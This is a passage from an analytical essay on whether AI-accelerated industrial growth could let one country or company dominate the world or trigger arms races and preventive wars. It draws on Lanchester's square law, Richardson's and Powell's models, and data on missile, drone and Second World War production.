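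Lanchester assumed that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If Blue has B units and Red has R,

dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −kB

where c and k measure how effective each Red and each Blue unit is. It follows that kB² − cR² stays the same throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is why the result is called the square law.

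If 1,000 Blue units fight 500 equally good Red ones until one side has none left, Lanchester's square law predicts that Blue will have √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, units left, a loss of about 134. A two-to-one advantage in numbers is a four-to-one advantage in fighting strength, so Red's units would have to be four times as effective to make the fight even. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies the law to 20 aircraft against 10 that are twice as good, and the larger force still wins with 14 left. In *Lanchester combat models* (2005), the mathematician Niall MacKay shows that the larger force would win even if the smaller one were three times as good, but would lose half its units.

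Under this law, if arsenals are in proportion to capacity, the follower's fighting strength relative to the leader's falls by a factor of four for each doubling it is behind. With the same three-month delay, if industry doubles every year, the leader would win but lose 46 per cent of its force, which might well deter it. If industry doubles every three months, the leader would lose 13 per cent, and if it doubles every month, less than 1 per cent.

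The law also implies that forces gain strength by combining. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other. If the two join up, their combined strength is nearly twice that of the 50,000. So a country with a moderate industrial lead might be able to beat each of its rivals separately but not an alliance of them.

All this depends on conditions that battles often fail to meet. Every unit must be within range of the enemy, aim at a particular target and move on to another once it has destroyed the first. Lanchester pointed out that the law breaks down when guns fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Strength is then proportional to numbers rather than to their square, and a force of 1,000 would lose 500 in destroying 500. MacKay notes that a defender can bring this about by spreading out and hiding.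 He also describes how a few very effective units can find targets easily among a crowd of weaker ones that cannot all fire at once. The smaller force can then win at least the early stages of a battle that it would lose under the square law.

The historical evidence for Lanchester's square law is weak. His equations fit Second World War battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes poorly, and the fitted exponents vary widely. One analysis of a range of battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7, so a two-to-one advantage in numbers would give only a 1.6-to-1 advantage in strength. MacKay suspects that the battles with good records were series of small engagements, but he concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. The square law is best treated as a favourable case for the larger side. It also suits fleets of drones or aircraft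 better than long-range missiles, which do not usually fight each other.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson mainly asks whether a country could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. If economies grow hyperbolically and bigger ones grow faster, the largest would eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force and calls his conclusions tentative.

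Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single unit. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through a lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The multiple presumably applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter would be more than the world's total. He adds that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

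No country, however, can make everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and an American government that broke off trade would have to reproduce what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the leader could separate gradually or accept a temporary loss. In his example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. Their shares of world output stay the same, and the leader soon recovers if its economy doubles at least once a year. But the losses might not be equal. A country that lacks one essential machine could stop growing while a smaller, more self-sufficient rival continued to grow.

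Members of a bloc might also hesitate for fear that their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what leaders have to invent, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. He also expects much of the new industry to appear outside the leading country. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the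 next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a US-led bloc extending its controls on chip exports to authoritarian rivals, or by a small group that had seized power. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep the leader below 90 per cent of world output.

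Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that copying would be too slow. Engineers need months to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and set up production. If AI had sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, the product would be obsolete long before they finished. Leaks would also dwindle, since few humans would know the important secrets. He compared a six-month lead at that pace to 50 years of ordinary military progress, and thought that even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

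Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. He argued that copiers start with more clues than inventors, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without comparable AI, and Davidson accepted that a six-month gap at such a moment could be very large. They still disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Davidson expected the burst of software progress to level off and other countries then to get AI about as good as the leader's, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the leader's factories to be multiplying so fast by then that the others could no longer catch up.

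This disagreement depends partly on how fast industry grows. Under the delay formula, a six-month head start gives a lead of only 1.4 to 1 if industry doubles every year, but 64 to 1 if it doubles every month. A country with 5 per cent of the world's capacity would have to double its own about every six weeks to overtake everyone else combined in six months, even if they did not grow. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore holds only if the leader is already large or doubles much faster than once a year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for an automated economy. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for weapon quality, because superior weapons might matter long before the leader had more factories.

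In Davidson's calculation, whether a single company could amass more physical capital than the rest of the world depends on how fast its capital doubles. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every year instead, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after human-level AI arrived, but he later decided that the company would have more time and better AI than he had assumed.

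*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma's 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, also examines whether leads fade or reinforce themselves. Its formal model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in AI quality, use of AI and computing hardware. Each gap can shrink as the follower catches up, but it can also widen the others. For example, better AI encourages wider use, and the income from that use pays for more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

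That share is not an estimate of probability, because Sytsma chose the strength of each effect at random from a wide range. Given the range for AI quality, the technology gap should have widened by itself in about five-eighths of the runs. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. Among the other runs, about one in 18 reached a hundredfold gap, nearly always because the leader kept reinvesting its extra income in hardware. Sytsma also cautions, in the online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model tracks income rather than military power and leaves out alliances.

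The length of the head start had little effect on whether the follower caught up. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs whether the leader started 3 months ahead or 24. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in runs where the blocs were already diverging. When investment responded quickly to profits, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a 3-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

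## Why rapid growth gives rivals reasons to arm or attack first

A lead in factories causes an arms race or a war only if governments also expect to gain from building or striking before their rivals do. Gubrud argued in 1997 that self-reproducing production would give them reasons to do both. Scholars who were not considering self-reproducing production have worked out more precisely when governments have such reasons, and their results help show how much of his argument depends on extremely fast growth.

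### Gubrud's argument

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* describes rivals with roughly equal technology and resources, whose machines copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. Weapons would cost these states very little, so Gubrud doubted that any would keep its arsenal far below what it could easily build. One state would cautiously add some weapons, the others would notice and do the same, and soon all would be doubling their forces. If one began an all-out build-up, the others would have to join at once, because each generation of copying they missed would halve their relative strength. Gubrud thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

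Small inequalities between rivals would increase the pressure to arm or attack first. A state that knew its technology or resources were slightly inferior might start arming early and in secret. Once its enemies found out, it might feel forced to use its lead before losing it. A power with a large existing arsenal might see a challenger catching up quickly and attack while it was still ahead. Gubrud doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to disarm all the others, but he expected the fear of such a lead to drive the race anyway.

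His argument about striking first mainly concerns places that no state owns, such as the oceans and near-Earth space, where rival forces can mingle. Once the build-up had filled the sea with tiny sensors, nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide. An attacker could secretly order its whole fleet to fire at the same moment. The victim could programme its forces to shoot back automatically, but an alarm cannot travel faster than light, and the machines need time to process it. If this takes one second, a weapon moving at three kilometres a second can hit anything within three kilometres before the victim's forces respond. The more crowded the forces are, the more an attacker can destroy in that time.

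Much of this changes if industry takes a year to double. A state that responds three months late is behind by only 1.2 to 1. A state could gain a lead of 4 to 1 over an equal only by growing for two years while its rival did nothing. A secret start also helps less, since a state with half its rival's capacity would need a year's head start to draw level. By Gubrud's test, such a race would be fairly stable between equals who watched each other and could respond. Forces would also become crowded more slowly. Halving the average distance between devices spread through a volume of sea or space takes eight times as many devices, or three doublings. That takes 45 minutes in Gubrud's fastest case and three years at one doubling a year.

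Even at the slower pace, a state that cannot match its rival's growth will fall behind, no matter how early it notices that growth, and forces crowded together still give a rival reason to launch a surprise attack.

### When cheap arms tip a race over

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe the causes of that war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

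dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

where x and y are the two states' levels of arms. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients a and b measure how strongly its own arms discourage it from adding more, which Richardson called fatigue. The constants g and h stand for grievances that would lead each state to arm even if its rival had nothing.

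If ab is greater than kl, the arsenals settle at a fixed level. If ab is smaller, they grow without limit. Suppose that each state adds 0.3 missiles a year for every missile its rival has, gives up 0.5 a year for every missile of its own, and adds 20 a year because of its grievances. Then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.09, and each state ends up with 100 missiles. Now suppose that restraint comes entirely from the cost of missiles, so that it weakens in proportion as they get cheaper:

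| Cost of a missile | Restraint (a and b) | ab | Outcome when kl = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | Each state settles at 100 missiles |
| 20% lower | 0.40 | 0.16 | Each settles at 200 |
| 30% lower | 0.35 | 0.12 | Each settles at 400 |
| 50% lower | 0.25 | 0.06 | No limit; from 100 each, about 420 each after ten years |

The race becomes unstable once the cost of a missile has fallen by 40 per cent. If industry doubles every year and the cost shrinks accordingly, that takes about nine months. But even if missiles were free, these arsenals would eventually double only about every 2.3 years, because k and l still limit how strongly the governments respond. Gubrud's race is so fast because he assumed that they would commit all their resources to it.

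Because the condition depends on the product of the coefficients, restraint on one side can make up for the lack of it on the other. If missiles become half as expensive for only one state, ab is 0.125 and the race still settles, with that state holding about 460 missiles and its rival about 310. The rival has three times as many as before, although the rival still pays the full price.

Richardson's equations leave out strategy and describe, in his words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no decision to attack, and a runaway race could in principle end in bankruptcy instead of war. Stability in them means only that arsenals stop growing, whereas Gubrud asked whether a state could gain by quickly pulling ahead. Smith adds that the restraint coefficient might reflect bureaucratic habit rather than cost, in which case cheaper weapons might not weaken it.

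The evidence is also limited. Richardson found support for his equations in the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, but lobbies within each country could have produced the same pattern even if neither alliance was reacting to the other. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fitted the equations better than most cases, but the relationship seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

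Later models included some of the strategic reasoning that earlier ones left out. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) modelled states that choose their arms with a possible nuclear war in mind, uncertain how well their weapons would work, and found a stable level of armament. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) considered weapons that become cheaper to make as output rises, as may happen when much of the cost is software. A race can then have several stable levels, and both sides are better off at a lower one. This suggests that two states might hold to a low level if they agreed on it before a build-up, but could get stuck at a high one if they waited.

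### Fighting before power shifts

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be a peaceful division that leaves both better off. They may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that they can fight even if neither is mistaken about anything.

Suppose that one state is declining and the other is rising. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and later with the higher probability p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the benefits at stake for good, and the winner takes everything that remains. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now when

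Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before its chances get worse, and the right side is what war destroys.

For example, let p be 0.3, Δ be 0.4 and d be 0.2. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, worth 56 per cent of the total. If it waits, the rising state will have a 70 per cent chance of winning and can demand 56 per cent for itself, leaving 44. The declining state therefore does better by fighting. The rising state would gladly promise it 60 per cent for ever, but once stronger, it would have reason to demand more. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to war, but both know that the guarantee would become worthless.

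The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can make concessions until it happens, at most letting its rival have everything in the meantime. If the declining state values each year's benefits 5 per cent less than the previous year's, this offer is better than fighting only if the reversal is at least nearly five years away. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of all weapons. To raise its chance from 30 to 70 per cent, the rising state must multiply its arsenal 5.4-fold relative to its rival's. That would take about 35 years if it gained 5 per cent a year on its rival, but 2.4 years if it doubled its arsenal every year and its rival's did not grow. Yearly doubling may therefore be fast enough to cause a preventive war, even though it is much too slow for Gubrud's race.

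Rapid growth also makes it harder for the rising state to offer the declining state enough to keep it from attacking. If output is about to grow a thousandfold, everything the rising state can hand over today is small compared with what the declining state stands to lose later.

Enough destruction can rule out this kind of war altogether. With d at 0.2, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift is large enough, which is one way to understand nuclear deterrence. But d measures lasting losses, and an industry that doubles every year could replace half of its plant in a year. A government that thought only about factories might therefore see war as less destructive than it does today. The model also assumes that victory removes the rival for good. A raid that set the rival's industry back by a year would halve its relative capacity but leave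 it growing.

Powell applies the same reasoning to surprise attacks. If a state wins with probability p + f when it strikes first and p − f when its enemy does, peace breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d. With d still at 0.2, striking first has to raise a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points, and being struck first has to lower it by the same amount. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its enemy. Gubrud's mingled fleets would meet this condition if surprise gave them that large an advantage, even if their owners had built them slowly.

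A state might also fight because keeping the peace has become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's simplest model, at least one of two states prefers war if arms take a larger share of their combined resources than war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of those resources, a permanent arms race that took half of both states' output would meet this condition. Cheap weapons would prevent this only if the states did not respond by buying many more.

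Powell later raised a doubt about his own theory. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that the shifts in power his theory requires seem very large, and that a state can offset at least part of such a shift by spending more on arms. In an industrial race, a declining state could do so by consuming less and building more factories. That would work if it had the same technology as its rival. Without that technology, it could make more weapons for a while, but only by slowing its own growth.

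### Uncertainty about who would win

Drexler thinks governments would seldom know enough to choose war on these grounds. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and that new weapons such as tanks, radar and small drones have repeatedly performed unexpectedly. States also know little about what their rivals have discovered. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, went undetected in US infrastructure for years.

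This kind of doubt can prevent a war in Powell's model. If the declining state sees only an even chance that its rival's growth will produce the feared 40-point shift, and otherwise expects no change, the expected shift is 20 points, below the 25 needed to justify fighting. But uncertainty also creates dangers, because one side's cautious preparations can look like aggression to the other, and a state that misjudges its rival may concede too little to avoid a war.

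Drexler also warns that the doubt might not last. A side that came to believe it was losing might take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. Accurate monitoring could therefore sometimes make war more likely by making a state certain that it is about to fall behind, even though it gives a state less reason to attack when it shows that a rival's growth is modest.

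### Abundance and the value of a safe share

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and an essay with the same title (2024), Drexler argued that enormous growth would weaken the motive to fight over resources. When two equal rivals share a fixed total, going from half to 90 per cent is a large gain. If the total is about to grow a thousandfold, keeping half would give each rival 1,000 times what it has today. Taking 90 per cent would raise that to 1,800 times, which seems hardly worth a war.

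Abundance discourages war mainly when the loser would get none of it. Economists often assume that each doubling of resources is equally valuable. On that assumption, an equal share of a thousandfold gain is worth about ten doublings, and taking 90 per cent of the total instead adds less than one more. If losing a war would leave a state with 1 per cent of what it has now, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent, compared with 89 per cent without the growth. But if the loser would still get a tenth of the enlarged total, the threshold is about 73 per cent with or without growth.

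Drexler recognises that the usual assumption does not fully support his argument. He argues that people care much more about doubling what they have today than about doubling a fortune they have yet to receive. If so, the future gains that make a preventive war tempting in Powell's calculation count for far less. This may well be true of consumer goods, but it is less convincing for military capacity, since a state may fear a rival with nine times as many factories however rich both are. Drexler accepts that desires for status and power over others limit his argument, and that it depends on finding a way for unequal states to be secure.

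### Restraint as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and races only if it expects the other to race. People often compare arms races to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed.

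People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. Winning alone would also be worth much less than it seems, because a system strong enough to defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a handful of people power over their own country.

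In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

This conclusion depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. If it were above 10, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* gives payoffs of this kind. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate, but a state that dominates a cooperative rival gets 100, and the rival loses 100. If both seek domination, each may gain or lose 100. Taken literally,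 these numbers always favour seeking domination, but against a cooperative rival it gains only 5 points more than cooperating. If the rival's noticing an attempt in time led to an even contest worth zero on average, a chance of detection above 5 per cent would remove this advantage.

Factories fit the trust dilemma less well than superintelligence does. A state that expanded its industry alone would get richer even if it never made a weapon, so keeping a promise not to grow would mean giving up that wealth. Keeping a promise not to use the new factories for weapons would mean giving up much less, but the reward for breaking it could be very high. Shulman and Armstrong point out that other states can punish a violation of a nuclear agreement afterwards, whereas a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any punishment. A state that converted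 a much larger industry to weapons before its rivals could respond might be strong enough too.

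## How fast missiles, interceptors and drones can be produced

How quickly a state could turn a larger industry into an arsenal depends a good deal on the weapon. Ukrainian workshops, which assemble small attack drones from ready-made parts, once doubled their monthly output in under four months. American makers of advanced interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, have needed about three years to double theirs. Figures for American output are unusually plentiful because the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 used up so many missiles. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026) estimates that US forces fired about 1,200 PAC-3 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, which was more than half of their stock and nearly two years' production.

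### American missiles

The Patriot air-defence system fires more than one kind of interceptor, and news reports often mix them up. Lockheed Martin makes the PAC-3 MSE, which destroys an incoming missile by colliding with it. Raytheon, part of the defence group RTX, makes the GEM-T, an improved PAC-2 that explodes close to its target. Raytheon plans to fill a $3.7 billion Ukrainian order for GEM-Ts partly from a new plant in Schrobenhausen, Germany (Raytheon, 2026). COMLOG, a joint venture between Raytheon and the German arm of the missile maker MBDA, operates the plant. This GEM-T production does not add to the supply of PAC-3s.

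Ruhe and Cicurel put Lockheed's new PAC-3 plant in Troy, Alabama, but according to Lockheed Martin (2026), the new building in Troy is for THAAD and the one for PAC-3 is in Camden, Arkansas. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is Lockheed's higher-altitude interceptor for ballistic missiles. The third missile in the table, Raytheon's Tomahawk, is a cruise missile for striking distant targets.

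| Missile | Maker | Recent yearly figure | Planned yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | Lockheed Martin | 620 delivered in 2025 | About 2,000 |
| THAAD | Lockheed Martin | Capacity of 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | Raytheon | About 200 delivered in 2026 | More than 1,000 |

Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that production of the PAC-3 MSE interceptor had risen by more than 60 per cent in two years, which gives a doubling time of just under three years. In January 2026 the company and the Pentagon agreed on a seven-year deal to raise capacity from about 600 to about 2,000 a year. The contract that followed in July, worth up to $58.6 billion, is meant to triple capacity by the end of 2030. Tripling in five years means doubling about every three, so the plan would continue the recent pace.

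Estimates differ on how much of that capacity already exists. Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis, considers 2,000 a year within reach of existing tooling. Ruhe and Cicurel also list 2,000 as the most that today's plants could make on multiple shifts, but they expect Lockheed to need until about 2030 to get there. Lockheed treats it as capacity it still has to build. Lockheed's account is more convincing, because a final assembly plant running extra shifts would soon run out of rocket motors.

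Lockheed Martin gives the current production rate for THAAD interceptors as 96 a year, but US forces have received none since 2023. Breaking Defense's *No THAADs til 2027* (2025) reported that interceptors bought in 2021 would not arrive until April 2027. The US government ordered only 37 in the 2026 fiscal year, then requested 857 for 2027, which would take nearly 18 years to make at the single-shift rate of 48 a year. A contract announced in Lockheed Martin's *$35 Billion THAAD Seven-Year Procurement Award Propels Acceleration Of Critical Missile Defense* (2026) is meant to quadruple production. If that takes the full seven years, output will double about every three and a half years.

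Tomahawk output has recently grown much faster. Raytheon (2026) delivered three times as many in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, a doubling time of under eight months, but it started from very low output. Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that the existing lines could make 250 a year on one shift and at most 600, while the government had been ordering about 60. Ynetnews, citing CSIS, gives 207 deliveries for 2026. The agreements that RTX (2026) announced in February run for up to seven years, and going from 200 to 1,000 a year in that time would mean doubling about every three years. Much of the recent increase may therefore have been a one-time gain from using idle capacity.

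CSIS estimates that restoring US stocks to their pre-war levels would take until late 2030 for Tomahawk and the end of 2029 for THAAD, according to PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*. For Patriot, Mark Cancian of CSIS gave four or five years in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), while Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* quotes him as saying a little more than three. Restocking is difficult partly because other countries are waiting for the same missiles, and about half of PAC-3 output goes to foreign buyers.

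The forecasts also depend on Congress providing the money. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, calls the 2027 budget "necessary but insufficient" for closing the gap, even with its large increase in purchases. Ruhe and Cicurel want stocks equal to 3.5 times what the war used, and calculate that reaching that level would take 3.5 to 6 years even with full funding.

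### What takes the time

*Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, puts the lead time between order and delivery at 24 months for a PAC-3 MSE and 30 months for its rocket motor. A long lead time delays any increase in production, but it does not by itself limit yearly output, since a plant can have thousands of missiles in progress at once. Park expects the first PAC-3s from the 2027 budget to arrive in May 2029.

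The time needed to build each missile also limits how fast output can grow. If deliveries double every year and each missile takes two years, the industry has to start four missiles for every one it finishes. If deliveries doubled every month, it would have to start about 17 million for every one it finished. No industry could do that, so the very fast build-ups Gubrud imagined would require weapons that take hours or days to make, however many factories a state had.

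The rocket motor is one of the slowest parts of a PAC-3 interceptor to make. Workers pour a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser into the case, where it has to cure, or harden, without cracks or bubbles. Robots could build and run more ovens and casting pits, which would let a plant cure more motors at once. They could do less to shorten the curing time of each batch, which depends on the propellant's chemistry. A new propellant might cure faster, but it would need its own testing.

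Material shortages can also delay motor production. The Jerusalem Post's *Critical rayon shortage threatens US Patriot missile production*, based on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of November 2026, describes how the heat-resistant fabric that lines the motor's nozzle is supplied. A Czech factory makes rayon thread and sends it to France, where ArianeGroup turns it into carbonised fabric. Park Aerospace in Kansas coats the fabric in resin, and L3Harris builds it into motors for Lockheed. Park Aerospace is the only certified supplier, and ArianeGroup has little fabric to spare. A new French production line should open in 2028 and an American plant around 2030. Robots might build those plants sooner, but they could not make ArianeGroup put American orders ahead of the French military's.

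Another company could make the fabric, but it would first have to pass a long series of tests. Park Aerospace's chief executive, Brian Shore, said that a maker could work for two years, "then at the last test it fails". The same difficulty affects seekers, the sensors in a missile's nose that find its target, and the specialised electronics behind them. Ruhe and Cicurel explain that many parts have only one approved supplier, and that approving a second can take years of testing for the whole missile. Some missiles have the seeker and processor built into the body, so even installing a better chip requires the entire design to be approved again.

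AI could probably shorten this stage by predicting which designs will fail, and it could also suggest substitutes for scarce materials. But engineers would still have to fire real motors and fly real missiles, at least until they trusted the simulations, and testing how a part ages is inherently slow. A government in a hurry could skip some tests and accept more duds. That might be sensible for a cheap drone, but much less so for an interceptor with one chance to stop a missile aimed at a city.

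Production of metal parts is much easier to speed up. *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* (Stone, 2026) reports that General Motors delivered its first PAC-3 housings in August 2026, 22 days after signing a contract. Such parts traditionally took months or years. The batch may have been small, but it suggests that a car maker's tools can do some military work almost at once. General-purpose robots moved from civilian plants could presumably switch to military machining, welding and inspection similarly quickly.

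Building new plants takes longer than making new parts. Lockheed is spending $8 billion to $9 billion on more than 20 sites by 2030. When a NATO agency ordered up to 1,000 GEM-Ts in January 2024, the makers expected the first deliveries in about three years and the German government expected the last in 2033, according to Fiorenza (2024). That schedule included expanding COMLOG's production and approving more suppliers. Robots could shorten construction, since Chinese firms have already built complex factories in under a year, but approval would still take time.

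Robots could help most with skilled labour. Ruhe and Cicurel point out that final assembly of a PAC-3 still needs welders, electricians, machinists and ordnance technicians who can do precise work by hand, and that training them can take years. Nearly 15 per cent of workers left the defence industry in 2024, more than double the rate in other manufacturing. Lockheed plans to triple PAC-3 capacity while increasing jobs at Camden from 1,200 to about 1,850, which would roughly double output per worker there. Once one robot had learned the work, manufacturers could copy its software to others, and they could keep the robots when orders fell.

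Uncertain orders delay production in a way that machines cannot fix. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* describes an industry designed for efficient peacetime production, with little spare capacity for emergencies. Companies will not pay for plants that may stand empty, and CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* documents large swings in THAAD orders from year to year. Ames (2026), in *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action*, states that the army committed no funds even when it signed the $58.6 billion PAC-3 contract. This delay is political, though, and a sufficiently frightened government could end it in weeks.

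### Cheap drones

Small drones avoid most of these delays. The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter with an explosive charge, which its pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Its motors, batteries and circuit boards are ordinary commercial goods, mostly from China, and a worker with a soldering iron can assemble one within a day. A failure rate of one in ten would be tolerable because the army can send another drone.

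Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council reported that monthly output of these drones rose from about 20,000 in early 2024 to about 200,000 a year later, doubling every 3.6 months on average. Growth then slowed. Ukrainian officials put the output of drones of all kinds at about 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and planned more than 7 million for 2026. Those figures imply a doubling time of 14 or 15 months.

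Russia's main long-range attack drone, the Geran-2, is a version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It needs an engine and a much larger body than a quadcopter, but output has still grown quickly. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that the factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, made about 640 a month in the first nine months of 2024, and that Russian output reached about 2,700 a month by mid-2025, not counting decoys. This implies a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia was making about 400 long-range drones of various types a day and aimed to reach 1,000.

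Syrskyi's production estimate looks high compared with the number of drones Russia has launched. Ukrainian counts, which include decoys, give about 54,000 launches in 2025, or about 150 a day. Russia may have been stockpiling drones, or the estimate may be too high. Launches grew almost fivefold from about 11,000 in 2024, which gives a doubling time of about five months. However, a country can launch more drones for a while without making more.

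To shoot these drones down, Ukraine makes small, fast interceptor drones that ram them or explode beside them. Officials reported an output of 100,000 in 2025 and an eightfold increase during the year, or one doubling every four months. The defence ministry then claimed deliveries of more than 1,500 a day in January 2026. These figures do not fit together very well, because if output had grown eightfold at a steady pace and totalled 100,000 for the year, it would have ended the year at about 650 a day. Output may have jumped suddenly at the end of the year, or the figures may be inflated. Interceptor drones do not replace PAC-3s, because they are far too slow to catch a ballistic missile.

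The Pentagon is trying to apply the same approach to larger weapons. It wants more than 10,000 low-cost, container-launched cruise missiles by 2030, and four companies are competing to supply them. Dilts (2026), in *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, expects such cheap systems to arrive in large numbers before the expanded output of advanced missiles does.

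### The United States in the Second World War

*Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, which compares four munitions after Russia's invasion, defines a surge as a temporary increase in production that does not mobilise the civilian economy. The current American missile programme fits this definition. The Second World War is the usual example of what full mobilisation can do.

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. The doubling time was about seven months from 1940 to 1941, nine months from 1941 to 1942, 14 months from 1942 to 1943, and about six years from 1943 to 1944. The last figure exaggerates the slowdown, because factories were switching to heavier aircraft and their output by weight still rose by more than 40 per cent.

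Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster. American yards delivered ships able to carry about 1.1 million tons in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943, doubling about every six months. Many were Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels that several yards built to one design from large prefabricated sections. The first took 244 days to build, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks. One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but that was a publicity exercise, with much of the ship ready beforehand.

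Part of this improvement came from practice. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule, based on aircraft production, that each doubling of the total number built cuts the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 20 per cent. If the first takes h hours, the nth takes

h × n^(−0.32)

so the thousandth takes about 11 per cent as long as the first. This is an experience curve like those that Forethought used for machinery, applied to labour.

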